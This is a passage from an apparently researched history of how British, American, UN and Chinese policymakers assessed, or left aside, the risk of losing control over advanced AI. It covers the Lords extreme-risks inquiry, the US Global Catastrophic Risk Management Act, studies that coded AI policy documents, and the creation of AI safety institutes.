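Officials can estimate the chance of a flood from records of past floods, but they have no such records for the loss of control over AI. The lack of records alone need not have kept AI off the risk register, because officials also score terrorist attacks with few useful statistics. The Lords committee noted that such estimates can be uncertain by at least a factor of ten, or a full point on the scale. Experts also disagreed about whether the danger from advanced AI was real. Choosing a scenario was hard too, because the range between the most likely outcome and the worst one includes everything from a faulty hospital program to human extinction.

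The two-year limit was a bigger obstacle. Suppose an official in 2019 thought there was a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7 per cent in any two-year period. But if the danger could come only from systems that nobody could build for another decade, the chance would be close to zero in each of the next five assessments. A government would need to pay for safety research, hire specialists and negotiate with other countries during those years.

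Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office secretariat responsible for the assessment, defended the limit by saying that forecasts become more uncertain over longer periods. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." A team at the Alan Turing Institute wanted officials to also score a risk's "velocity", meaning how fast it could go from unlikely to likely. That score would have suited AI, since GPT-3 appeared only a year after the 2019 assessment and surprised many specialists.

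Advanced AI also had no obvious lead department. The health department led on pandemics and the environment department on environmental risks. A small office shared by the digital and business departments handled AI policy, but it mainly encouraged people to use the technology. The Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office could each have taken responsibility for part of the problem or left it to the others.

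Having a lead department did not guarantee good preparation, either. Charlotte Pickles told the committee that the health department's pandemic plan had fundamental flaws and that some other departments had hardly planned at all. The Cabinet Office secretariat had no power to formally audit departments' plans.

### The Lords inquiry on extreme risks

The House of Lords appointed the committee in October 2020, during the pandemic. Parliament was unlikely to produce a group more receptive on AI. Its members included Lord Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Lord Browne, a visiting researcher there, and Lord Clement-Jones of the Lords AI committee. The committee received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses.

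A House of Lords committee devoted a session on 13 January 2021 to technology. Stephen Cave, director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, said that the national risk assessment covered only two digital threats, cyberattacks and disinformation, but he did not want AI added as a third (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). He asked the peers to imagine a similar committee considering the steam engine 200 years earlier. Its members might have worried about exploding engines and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the rapid growth of cities.

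Cave suggested listing a small number of outcomes to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of essential infrastructure, and asking every department how AI might contribute to each. This is a good way to find dangers that cross departmental boundaries. It works less well for loss of control, which departments would be asked about only if it were listed as an outcome itself. The approach could also make responsibility for AI even less clear. Cave recognised part of this difficulty, calling the accountability of lead departments "crucial", although he thought it encouraged them to work in isolation.

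Simon Beard of CSER criticised the assessment for considering only the immediate future, and for treating risks as events that strike from outside. Officials paid most attention to attacks, some to accidents and very little to weaknesses in whole systems. Beard said technological risks need action now, even though they will not reach their full extent for years. CSER had similarly found that the Ministry of Defence assessed the risks of new technology before buying it, but only under current conditions, even though the equipment might stay in use for 30 years.

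Beard also warned the peers that trained forecasters can predict well about 12 months ahead, but that there is no real evidence that any individual does better than others beyond that. This supports Hargreaves's point about uncertainty but not his conclusion, because a government can decide to prepare for something without a precise probability, as people do when they insure a house.

Nobody on the committee asked whether people might lose control of a highly capable system. Rees asked about AI-assisted cyberattacks. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* had tried GPT-3 and was worried about disinformation. He mentioned existential risk only to show how much experts disagree, with Stuart Russell at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other. Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce came closest to the alignment problem by pointing out that an AI system can behave exactly as its developers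 expect and still be "reliably nefarious". She said that public discussion of AI was not yet mature enough for people to ask proper questions about safety, and that it needed to mature quickly.

In its report of 3 December 2021, the committee concluded that the government's method had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and that a single two-year limit was wrong for many dangers. Members wanted the country to build general resilience rather than try to predict each disaster, so that it could cope with a long power cut whatever the cause. Such resilience would help after an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid, but much less if the AI system responsible were still running and people could not stop it.

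The report's summary warns about the malicious use of technology but does not mention AI. According to CSER, when the peers discussed foresight methods, they quoted Beard's advice that the work should be transparent, open to challenge and done by a diverse group. Clement-Jones later said in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that he had joined the committee hoping to deal with extreme and existential risks, particularly those from technologies such as AI.

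The committee also found that the government had no plans to use findings from its new Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the national risk assessment. The prime minister had announced the office in June 2021, and it would scan the horizon for emerging technologies. Officials could therefore have spotted a dangerous development in AI without anyone adding it to the list of risks to prepare for.

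Like the Lords AI committee, this one ceased to exist once it had reported, according to the House of Lords. The government had replied by 18 March 2022, when a member of the committee cited the response in a speech reported by CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* answered the recommendations and described work already under way. The whole House did not debate the report until January 2023.

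The government acted on part of the criticism, although ministers had already promised in March 2021 to review the method. In the next public register, published in August 2023, officials assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. They also named AI as a "chronic" risk, one that develops over a long period, but did not score it.

### What the foresight bodies wrote

Officials who write foresight reports can look much further ahead because they don't have to assign tasks. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence published an edition of *Global Strategic Trends* that looked ahead to 2050, while the rest of the government was scoring the risk of emergencies over the next two years. The report was background for defence planners and did not commit any department to act.

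The US National Intelligence Council, which does long-term analysis for the intelligence agencies, has published its Global Trends series every four years since 1997. Its *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* explains that the series aims to help policymakers early in each administration prepare for a range of futures, not to predict one. The 2017 edition warned mainly that automation and AI might change industries faster than economies could adjust.

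The 2021 edition came out on 8 April, according to *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures*, a blog post from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The edition's technology chapter, ODNI's *Structural Forces*, briefly defines general AI, then discusses AI's effects on jobs, privacy, ethics and war without returning to general AI.

The chapter's last paragraph covers existential risks, which the analysts described as threats that could damage life on a global scale. They listed "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war, and called these risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning anthropogenic, or caused by people. They did not explain how AI might run away or say how likely this was. They argued that identifying and planning for such risks could provide some resilience, even though the events are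 hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for.

The European Parliament's research service covered the subject in more depth in a March 2018 essay collection, *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?* Its contributors disagreed. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, dismissed fears of runaway intelligence. He argued that a system becomes more intelligent only by meeting new challenges, and that each improvement needs extensive testing. Olle Häggström argued that optimism about AI is rational only if people take the danger of a badly aligned superintelligence seriously. Thomas Metzinger, who joined the European Commission's expert group that June, wanted a ban on research that could lead to artificial consciousness.

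Bentley's argument gives a reason to expect slow progress in tasks that require physical experiments. It is weaker for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check thousands of attempts quickly. But the Parliament had commissioned the essays to inform its members, who did not have to resolve the disagreement or act on it.

The United Nations came closest to proposing that somebody take responsibility for extreme risks. In *Our Common Agenda*, published in September 2021, Secretary-General António Guterres called for work to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. He proposed a report on global risks every five years and an emergency platform that would bring governments together in a major crisis. Separately, in his main proposal on AI, he suggested that a global agreement on digital technology could promote regulation that kept AI in line with shared values.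 All of these proposals depended on the member states, because the Secretary-General cannot order them to make plans.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The National Intelligence Council's paragraph reached American legislators. In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the government to assess global catastrophic risk. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), cited Global Trends 2040 on the value of preparing for unlikely disasters, though this does not show that the Council's work inspired the bill.

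The committee's report named AI as a technology that people might abuse with catastrophic results. The sponsors went further in a press release from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, which listed "AI systems gone awry" among the events for which the government was unprepared. That phrase fits a loss of control better than misuse. The law does not name AI, but its reference to "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies is broad enough to cover both.

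In December 2022, Congress passed a weaker version of the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) as part of a defence law.

| | Bill as introduced, June 2022 | Act, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A new committee of agencies, with a representative of the president as co-chair | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency |
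| Who reports to Congress | The president | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| National Intelligence Council | A member of the committee | Not among the bodies listed for consultation |
| Forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Review of early-warning systems | Required | Not required |
| Strategy for meeting people's basic needs | Within a year | No deadline |

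Even so, the Act suited advanced AI much better than the British register did. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the Secretary to give Congress expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years, 15 times as long as the British limit. Experts must estimate the likelihood and consequences of the most worrying threats where they credibly can, and state how uncertain they are. The Secretary must also list threats "that may have very low likelihood". Officials therefore could not leave out AI just because they had no past frequency to measure or the risk seemed distant.

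Congress gave the Secretary the job of assessing these risks but not of reducing them. The Act provides no new authority except to coordinate and help produce the assessments and reports, so it would not stop a company from building an AI system that the company could not control. The Act's other main requirement is a strategy for supplying food, communications, health care and other basic needs after a catastrophe. Officials must assume that infrastructure has failed and that the armed forces may be too busy to help. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its completion, but the strategy has no deadline, so officials could postpone both indefinitely.

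The first report was due on 23 December 2023. The department and FEMA turned to a federally funded research centre run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation, where Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) produced the assessment. RAND announced it in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline. The researchers examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They found that the risk was rising for AI and other threats that people create.

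The list of six matches the examples in the Act, except that AI replaces "emerging technologies". ChatGPT had been in use for almost two years by then, so the choice of AI is only weak evidence of what Congress had in mind in 2022.

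## Why governments wrote about competitiveness and ethics

Few of the officials who planned for disasters or wrote about AI considered the two subjects together. To find out what governments wrote about instead, several research teams have coded documents, which means sorting passages into categories and comparing or counting them. The results show which subjects dominated but not why. Researchers and people involved in the process have suggested at least six reasons, and each fits only part of the record.

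### What the studies measured

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared three 2016 reports: one by the White House, one by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, and Mady Delvaux's draft for the European Parliament. They thought all three dealt adequately with various ethical, social and economic topics but lacked a long-term strategy, meaning a view of what kind of society people want to build with AI. The paper did not discuss general AI or superintelligence, although the reports had mentioned machines at least as intelligent as people, and it left out that Delvaux's draft had raised the survival of the species.

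*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents, including 18 from government agencies and 19 from companies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Harm mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury.

The study had no category for loss of control, even though its sample included OpenAI's charter, which is about artificial general intelligence, and the Asilomar principles, which cover superintelligence. "Aligning AI with human values" was recorded as one of several ways to do good. The figures are therefore good evidence that governments and companies shared a vocabulary, but they don't show how many guidelines mentioned superintelligence.

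Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, looking for a common story instead of counting terms. In all four countries they found much the same story, that AI is an unstoppable revolution, that the country must not fall behind, and that national leaders must take charge because the future is uncertain. A German technology strategy warned that "the fast beat the slow". Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this story is inconsistent, because leaders cannot do much to steer a technology that nobody can influence. Their American documents start in 2018, so they leave out the 2016 White House report, which had a page on general AI.

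*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2021) used a broader sample of 49 European and American documents from 2016 to 2018, including some by think tanks, consultancies and campaigners. Many of the writers worried that a few large companies controlled AI. They wanted the state to promote the technology, reduce its risks and involve the public. The researchers excluded ethics guidelines and replies to public consultations. That was reasonable for a study of policy, but people worried about superintelligence had made much of their case in such replies.

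*Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) found 97 mentions of existential risks in the United Nations' digital library, 67 of which were about nuclear war. Only 30 were about other dangers or existential risk in general.

### A count of American documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent of these studies, examined 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored how fully each document covered 24 kinds of risk. A few sentences on a risk counted as a mention, while detailed coverage required specific measures against it.

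| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail | Detailed share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and other security flaws | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Competition that makes unsafe AI more likely | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 | 26% |
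| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 19% |

About one document in 18 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, and one in 68 covered it in detail. These figures include three years after ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence of how common the subject was before 2023. They are also more likely to be too high than too low, because MIT, which ran the coding project, found that the model it used tended to report coverage where there was little or none. The model may have counted some documents that only urged America to compete. MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns against using the results for another category, "governance failure", because the model applied that category incorrectly.

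Hung and colleagues gave every document equal weight, so a section of a flood-forecasting law that suggests AI as a topic for research fellowships counted as much as a president's executive order.

Language limits the other studies too. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 national strategies that were not in English, and Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from individual African or South American countries.

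Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American officials about AI in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Republicans' support for regulation rose towards a majority between the two surveys. But local officials do not write national strategies, so the surveys are weak evidence of what the people who wrote them believed.

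Governments' motives are harder to establish than the content of their documents. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, a review of the research literature, notes that scholars have not explored the policymaking process enough. The best available way to test each explanation is to check whether it fits what governments wrote, including the exceptions.

### Experts said general AI was far off

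If experts' forecasts explain why governments wrote about competitiveness and ethics, we would expect officials to have cited those forecasts and to have paid more attention to general AI as the forecast timelines shortened. The White House did cite experts' forecasts in 2016, and some independent experts approved of the resulting report. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, wrote in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) that the report "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity. He found progress towards general AI disappointing and saw no sign of improvement in the foreseeable future.

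Bundy thought that AI might cause a period of mass unemployment, and he criticised the White House for saying nothing about the personal data that Facebook and Google were collecting. He also wanted officials to explain narrow AI to the public, because people assume that a machine that excels at Go could at least cope with driving a car. His review is good evidence that a well-informed person could worry about AI's effects and still consider superintelligence a poor use of officials' time.

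This explanation works less well for later years. The White House budget office excluded general AI from its guidance a few months after GPT-3 appeared, but British ministers decided a year later to take the risk seriously. Experts also disagreed about the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

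Officials therefore had to decide which experts to trust. The Government of Canada (2023) credits "a handful of influential thinkers and organizations" with bringing existential risks to policymakers' attention, and adds that critics had raised strong doubts about some of their arguments. Officials who saw the concern as a small group's project could easily have discounted it.

### Companies preferred voluntary ethics

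Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group, accused companies of "ethics washing", or joining a debate about ethics to delay or prevent laws. According to Klöver and Fanta, his examples included a Facebook-funded ethics institute in Munich and the codes that companies such as Google and SAP had written for themselves. He thought politicians sometimes did something similar by setting up expert commissions instead of regulating.

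Some of the evidence is consistent with companies wanting to keep control. The expert group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because members feared that they would not finish the voluntary guidelines on time. This delay suited companies that opposed new laws, whether or not they had sought it. Jobin and colleagues found that calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies that wanted to keep control would have reason to avoid audits, because an outside auditor can embarrass them or force them to change a product.

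But the theory explains why the rules were voluntary better than it explains why they left out general AI. A promise to be careful with superintelligence would not have burdened most companies in 2018, since none of them had built it. OpenAI put general AI at the centre of its charter and raised the subject with Congress. In the European group, ethicists from outside industry reportedly led the resistance to the passage on long-term risk. Voluntary ethics rules also did not prevent legislation for long, since the Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines.

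### Ethics scholars saw a distraction

In June 2016, Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society, wrote in *The New York Times* that anxiety about superintelligence was a distraction from the discrimination existing systems might already be causing. The next month she co-hosted the White House's AI workshop in New York. Her argument depends on attention being limited. If a minister has one hour for AI and uses it to discuss machines that may never exist, there is no time left to ask why a court's software rates black defendants as more dangerous.

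People who held this view had a reason to keep general AI out of policy, and the dispute in the European group is the best evidence that some of them acted on it. Some academics who study policy also write about the subject with some impatience. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues call Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings "alarmist statements". Bareis and Katzenbach use the supposedly imminent arrival of general AI as an example of a myth, though they add that a myth, as they use the word, need not be false.

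However, the argument explains the competitiveness frame poorly. Ethicists had little say over industrial strategies, defence plans or research budgets, which also mostly left out loss of control.

Philosophers still debate whether the argument is correct, for example in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The European group's experience offers some support for it, since its members spent so long arguing about general AI. But in 2016 the White House wrote about a page on general AI and still discussed fairness at length. Some measures, such as hiring technical experts, also serve both purposes.

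*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses one text from each camp to contrast people worried about existential risk, critics of present-day AI, and accelerationists, who want faster progress. Campaigners do divide this way, but officials did not have to choose a side. In its 2016 research plan, the White House called for work on both present and long-term safety.

### Rivalry with China rewarded talk of winning

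A politician can offer voters jobs and security by promising to beat a rival, but has little to offer them by warning about a hypothetical machine. If rivalry shaped the documents, countries that think they are in a race should use the strongest language about winning. China's 2017 plan and American documents fit this pattern. The Defense Department warned in its AI strategy that failing to adopt AI would erode "cohesion among allies and partners" and reduce the country's access to markets, as Bareis and Katzenbach show.

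Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this language in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They identified three dangers:

- Talk of a race can make countries suspicious of each other and discourage them from discussing safety, even if there is no race.
- A real race can tempt developers to save time by cutting back on safety work.
- The winner might gain too much power over everyone else.

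The first danger matters most for explaining the documents, because governments that treat safety as a handicap have a reason not to mention it.

However, governments with no prospect of leading the world in AI wrote about growth too. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines strategies and policy frameworks from 13 African countries and the African Union. It calls one group "Development Champions" because they treat AI mainly as a source of growth and pay limited attention to risk. Ulnicane points out that the language of competitiveness is also older than the rivalry.

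Competition did not always displace concern about general AI. British ministers addressed both in the same strategy, and the Beijing principles of 2019 covered superintelligence while warning against a "malicious AI race". Rivalry made the language more urgent, but governments would probably have written a lot about growth without it.

### Ministries worked through their existing mandates

A transport ministry already regulates cars, so it writes about driverless cars. A data protection office writes about privacy, and a business department writes about productivity. If officials mainly apply the powers they already have, a risk that belongs to no department will probably get little attention, however likely people think it is.

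Much of the record fits the explanation that governments wrote about issues for which they already had rules and officials. Cath and colleagues complained that the White House wanted to fit AI into existing national priorities and existing rules for industries such as cars and aircraft. Hung and colleagues found that privacy and security, which already had their own rules and officials, came up in far more documents than AI pursuing its own goals. Nuclear war, which accounted for most of the United Nations' mentions of existential risk, had been the subject of treaties and negotiations for decades. The explanation also accounts for the focus on competitiveness and ethics, because governments had long had officials working on industry and on individual rights.

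It predicts less well how much detail a risk received. Only 22 per cent of the documents that mentioned security flaws covered them in detail, compared with 26 per cent for AI pursuing its own goals. The second figure comes from just 38 documents, but it suggests that the main difficulty was getting the subject into a document at all.

Governments can also create new mandates. Congress set up a commission on AI and national security in 2018, and later told a separate committee to report on progress towards general AI. Existing mandates explain why officials did not take up general AI on their own initiative, but not why political leaders seldom told them to.

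### No incident forced the issue

Governments often act after something goes wrong. The Cambridge Analytica scandal put Facebook users' privacy at the top of Robin Kelly's questions in Congress, and Covid-19 led the House of Lords to examine extreme risks. Before 2023 no AI system had escaped its developers' control and done serious damage, so ministers faced no public anger or inquiry into why they had failed to prepare.

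This fits the timing well, but a disaster is not always necessary. The United Nations was already working on near-Earth objects when Boyd and Wilson urged it to do something similar for AI, although no asteroid has destroyed a city in modern times. Astronomers can track asteroids and study the craters that earlier ones left, which makes it easier to accept that the danger is real. Nobody could point to comparable evidence for loss of control over AI.

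Politicians' language changed after the release of ChatGPT, even though it was not a disaster. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had written in 2021 of keeping AI in line with shared values. He later warned of an "existential threat" from the runaway development of AI, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. A demonstration that anyone could try seems to have had some of the effect an incident would have had. If a similar product had appeared in 2018, governments might have discussed the risk earlier, even with the same experts, companies and ministries.

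### Whether the choice was right at the time

Later evidence cannot settle this. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that in late 2025 a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. Officials in 2016 had no comparable evidence. They had a few surveys with low response rates and a philosophical argument that many AI researchers rejected, and no system then came close to general intelligence.

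Governments had plenty of evidence that existing software caused harm, and they could do something about that harm. Detailed rules for general AI would have been guesswork, since nobody knew how such a system would work or who would build it. Even Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was worried about the long-term risk, advised MPs not to try to settle it through legislation. On that evidence, governments were right to spend most of their effort on jobs, privacy, bias and safety in existing products.

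Doing almost nothing about the long-term risk was harder to justify, because the people most worried about it had asked for so little. Huw Price wanted one advisory body, and Toby Ord's later proposal would have needed at most 48 civil servants. A government could have paid for either without neglecting present harms, and could have ended it if the danger had later seemed less likely.

The case for waiting also weakened in mid-2020, when GPT-3 showed some of the signs of progress towards general AI that researchers had described to the White House in 2016.

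## What governments had built by 2022 and how it was used after ChatGPT

In June 2023, three years after the release of GPT-3, the British department responsible for AI had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a researcher with experience of "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the time. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just arrived to lead a new team there, gave these figures that September in a progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He did not count the intelligence agencies, and a low starting point made his own hiring look more impressive. But the figure is consistent with other evidence. By the end of 2022 the British and American governments had several AI offices and committees, mostly for promoting the technology and writing principles for its use, and few people who could test a powerful model.

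### Britain's AI offices and advisers

Three national bodies worked on British AI policy. None of them could regulate a company.

| Body | Started | Role | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | 2018 | Civil servants who ran AI policy for the digital and business departments | Merged into the new science and technology department in February 2024 |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018 | Advice on the responsible use of data and AI | Lost its advisory board in 2023 and its name in 2024 |
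| AI Council | 2019 | Outside experts who advised ministers and encouraged businesses to use AI | Last met in June 2023 |

Britain's 2022 plan for AI regulation left most of the work to existing regulators. That year, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found that these regulators lacked AI expertise, money and coordination, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman.

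The government closed the AI Council because its members' terms were ending, according to the UK Government's *AI Council* (2023), and promised to consult a wider group of experts. It gave a similar reason for ending the ethics centre's board. Computer Weekly reported that Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, said "there was no conversation with me" beforehand. In October 2023 Wendy Hall, whose 2017 review had led to the Office for AI and the AI Council, told a House of Lords committee that no independent board was advising the government on AI strategy as a whole. She was not sure whether she was still the national AI skills champion.

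### What became of the 2021 promises

In its 2021 strategy, the UK government promised horizon scanning for AI safety within six months and work on catastrophic risks in a year or more. Its first progress report on the strategy, published in July 2022, listed dozens of activities, including £117 million for doctoral training and a map of England's crops made with AI. The report mentioned neither promise, and neither was among its priorities for the next 12 months. The closest item was the ethics centre's plan for a market in AI assurance, in which companies would pay others to check that their systems work as claimed.

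Probably little of the promised work had happened, though some may have gone on in private. Ministers use progress reports to show what they have delivered, and there was no obvious reason to keep horizon scanning for AI safety secret. But the promise on catastrophic risks involved the security services, which seldom publish their plans. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist with a role in national security, told the House of Lords in 2023 that some national security organisations had a "quite advanced" approach to AI, unlike the rest of government.

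According to the House of Lords Library, the science and technology department set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, a team to coordinate government work on AI risks, including loss of control. Its role closely resembles the coordination promised in 2021, but it came about 18 months after the deadline for horizon scanning.

The delay left governments less time to act. In 2016 researchers had asked MPs for a commission like Mary Warnock's inquiry into IVF. In September 2023 Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, reminded the House of Lords that Britain's IVF law came 12 years after the first IVF birth, and said of AI, "We do not have 12 years."

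### American offices and unmet duties

In January 2021 Congress created a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI, but individual agencies still had to do most of that work. To check whether they were doing it, Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public records in October and November 2022 for evidence that the government had met 45 requirements (*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023). The requirements came from President Trump's two executive orders on AI and from the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Congress had passed to help agencies use AI well.

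They found that:

- they could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements, or at most 17;
- about 88 per cent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so;
- about half the agencies had published no list of their own uses of AI, including some that clearly used machine learning.

The first figure is a minimum, because agencies may have met some requirements without announcing it. But agencies had to publish the plans and lists, so any agency that did not publish them failed to meet the requirement.

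Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, along with vague instructions about which agencies and systems the rules covered. They cited an estimate that 60 per cent of people who completed machine learning doctorates in 2020 went into industry and less than 2 per cent into government.

The findings suggest that the US government was badly prepared to supervise advanced AI, since listing one's own software is much easier than inspecting another organisation's most capable model. But some agencies may have been able to produce the lists and given them a low priority. Full compliance would not have helped much with general AI either, because the missing plans came under the 2020 White House guidance, whose definition excluded general AI.

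Congress put the existing duty to list uses of AI into law in December 2022, in the same defence act that required a report on global catastrophic risk. President Biden's October 2023 order continued and expanded the 2020 requirements, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

### From NIST's framework to the US AI Safety Institute

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which had finished its risk framework that January. Elham Tabassi, who had led work on the framework, became the institute's chief technology officer. Under Biden's order, NIST also wrote a generative AI companion to the framework, which it published in July 2024.

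The institute was supposed to test companies' models itself, which was new. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it do so before and after release. It needed people from outside for this work. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that both the White House and British MPs had cited in 2016.

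NIST had little money for the new work. In January 2024 an industry representative called $10 million "inadequate", according to Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024). Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists blamed Congress and the White House science office for neglecting the "suffocation of NIST" for years. Both critics wanted NIST to have more money, but Britain's institute began with £100 million, which supports their view.

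The institute continued to operate after President Trump revoked Biden's order. In June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it at NIST.

Research policy changed less. The US government's May 2023 research plan kept all eight strategies from the 2019 version and added a ninth, according to AIhub's *Latest AI announcements from the US government include updated strategic plan* (2023).

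### China's measures on generative AI

China already had rules that covered chatbots and a regulator with a filing system for algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which had led work on the deep synthesis rules, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August.

The final text refers to the earlier rules by name, which is much stronger evidence of continuity than a shared theme or a similar date. Companies must label generated images and video as the deep synthesis rules require. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file its algorithm under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

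Chinese regulators added duties on training data, including a requirement that it come from lawful sources. But they exempted research and development of models not offered to the public in China, so the new rules, like the earlier ones, did not cover models kept in a laboratory.

### Who built the British taskforce

Britain's existing advisers had some part in starting the taskforce. In December 2022 the AI Council sent ministers a memo urging the government to build national capability in foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The government announced a taskforce in March 2023, and the next month the council tried to shape its work with a briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023).

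The briefing proposed seven functions for Britain's work on these models. The first was rigorous testing of what the models could and could not do, and others included economic growth, wider use of AI and national security. The harms it listed included bias, false information and job losses, but not loss of control. Nick Jennings, who had reassured MPs about out-of-control AI in 2016, contributed to the briefing.

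At first the taskforce had similar aims. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government gave it £100 million to secure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage the use of safe and reliable models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, and discussed existential risk. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, and his government appointed Hogarth and shifted the taskforce's focus to safety and extreme risk.

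The people who ran the taskforce were mostly new to AI policy in government. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design it in spring 2023, TIME reported. The government's experience of the pandemic was arguably more useful for this job than its five years of AI policy. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's office and had run a Covid strategy team. The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid vaccines, and a data science team in Downing Street helped it get computing power.

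Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only researcher Hogarth found, is a possible link to the earlier period. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that by August 2024 he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years, which would mean he started in 2022. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had paused his doctorate to join in April 2023. Hogarth's account is more specific, and even if the earlier date is right, Rajkumar would be only one person linking the two periods.

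The technical knowledge already existed, but mostly outside government. British governments had heard from a small community of researchers for years but had hired few of them. The taskforce recruited Yarin Gal from Oxford and worked with David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge. It also partnered with the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-written the 2022 guidance on severe risks for users of NIST's framework. Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Jade Leung, later its chief technology officer, had helped found GovAI.

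Hiring was quick once it began. The first researcher had three years of experience with frontier AI, and eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the team had more than 50 years between them. A few veterans can account for much of such a total, but according to the AI Safety Institute, it also had more than 30 technical researchers within about a year. Jack Clark, who had asked Congress for a "measurement moonshot" in 2018 and later co-founded Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a government body to go badly wrong, but he found that it tested Anthropic's models as quickly as a start-up would.

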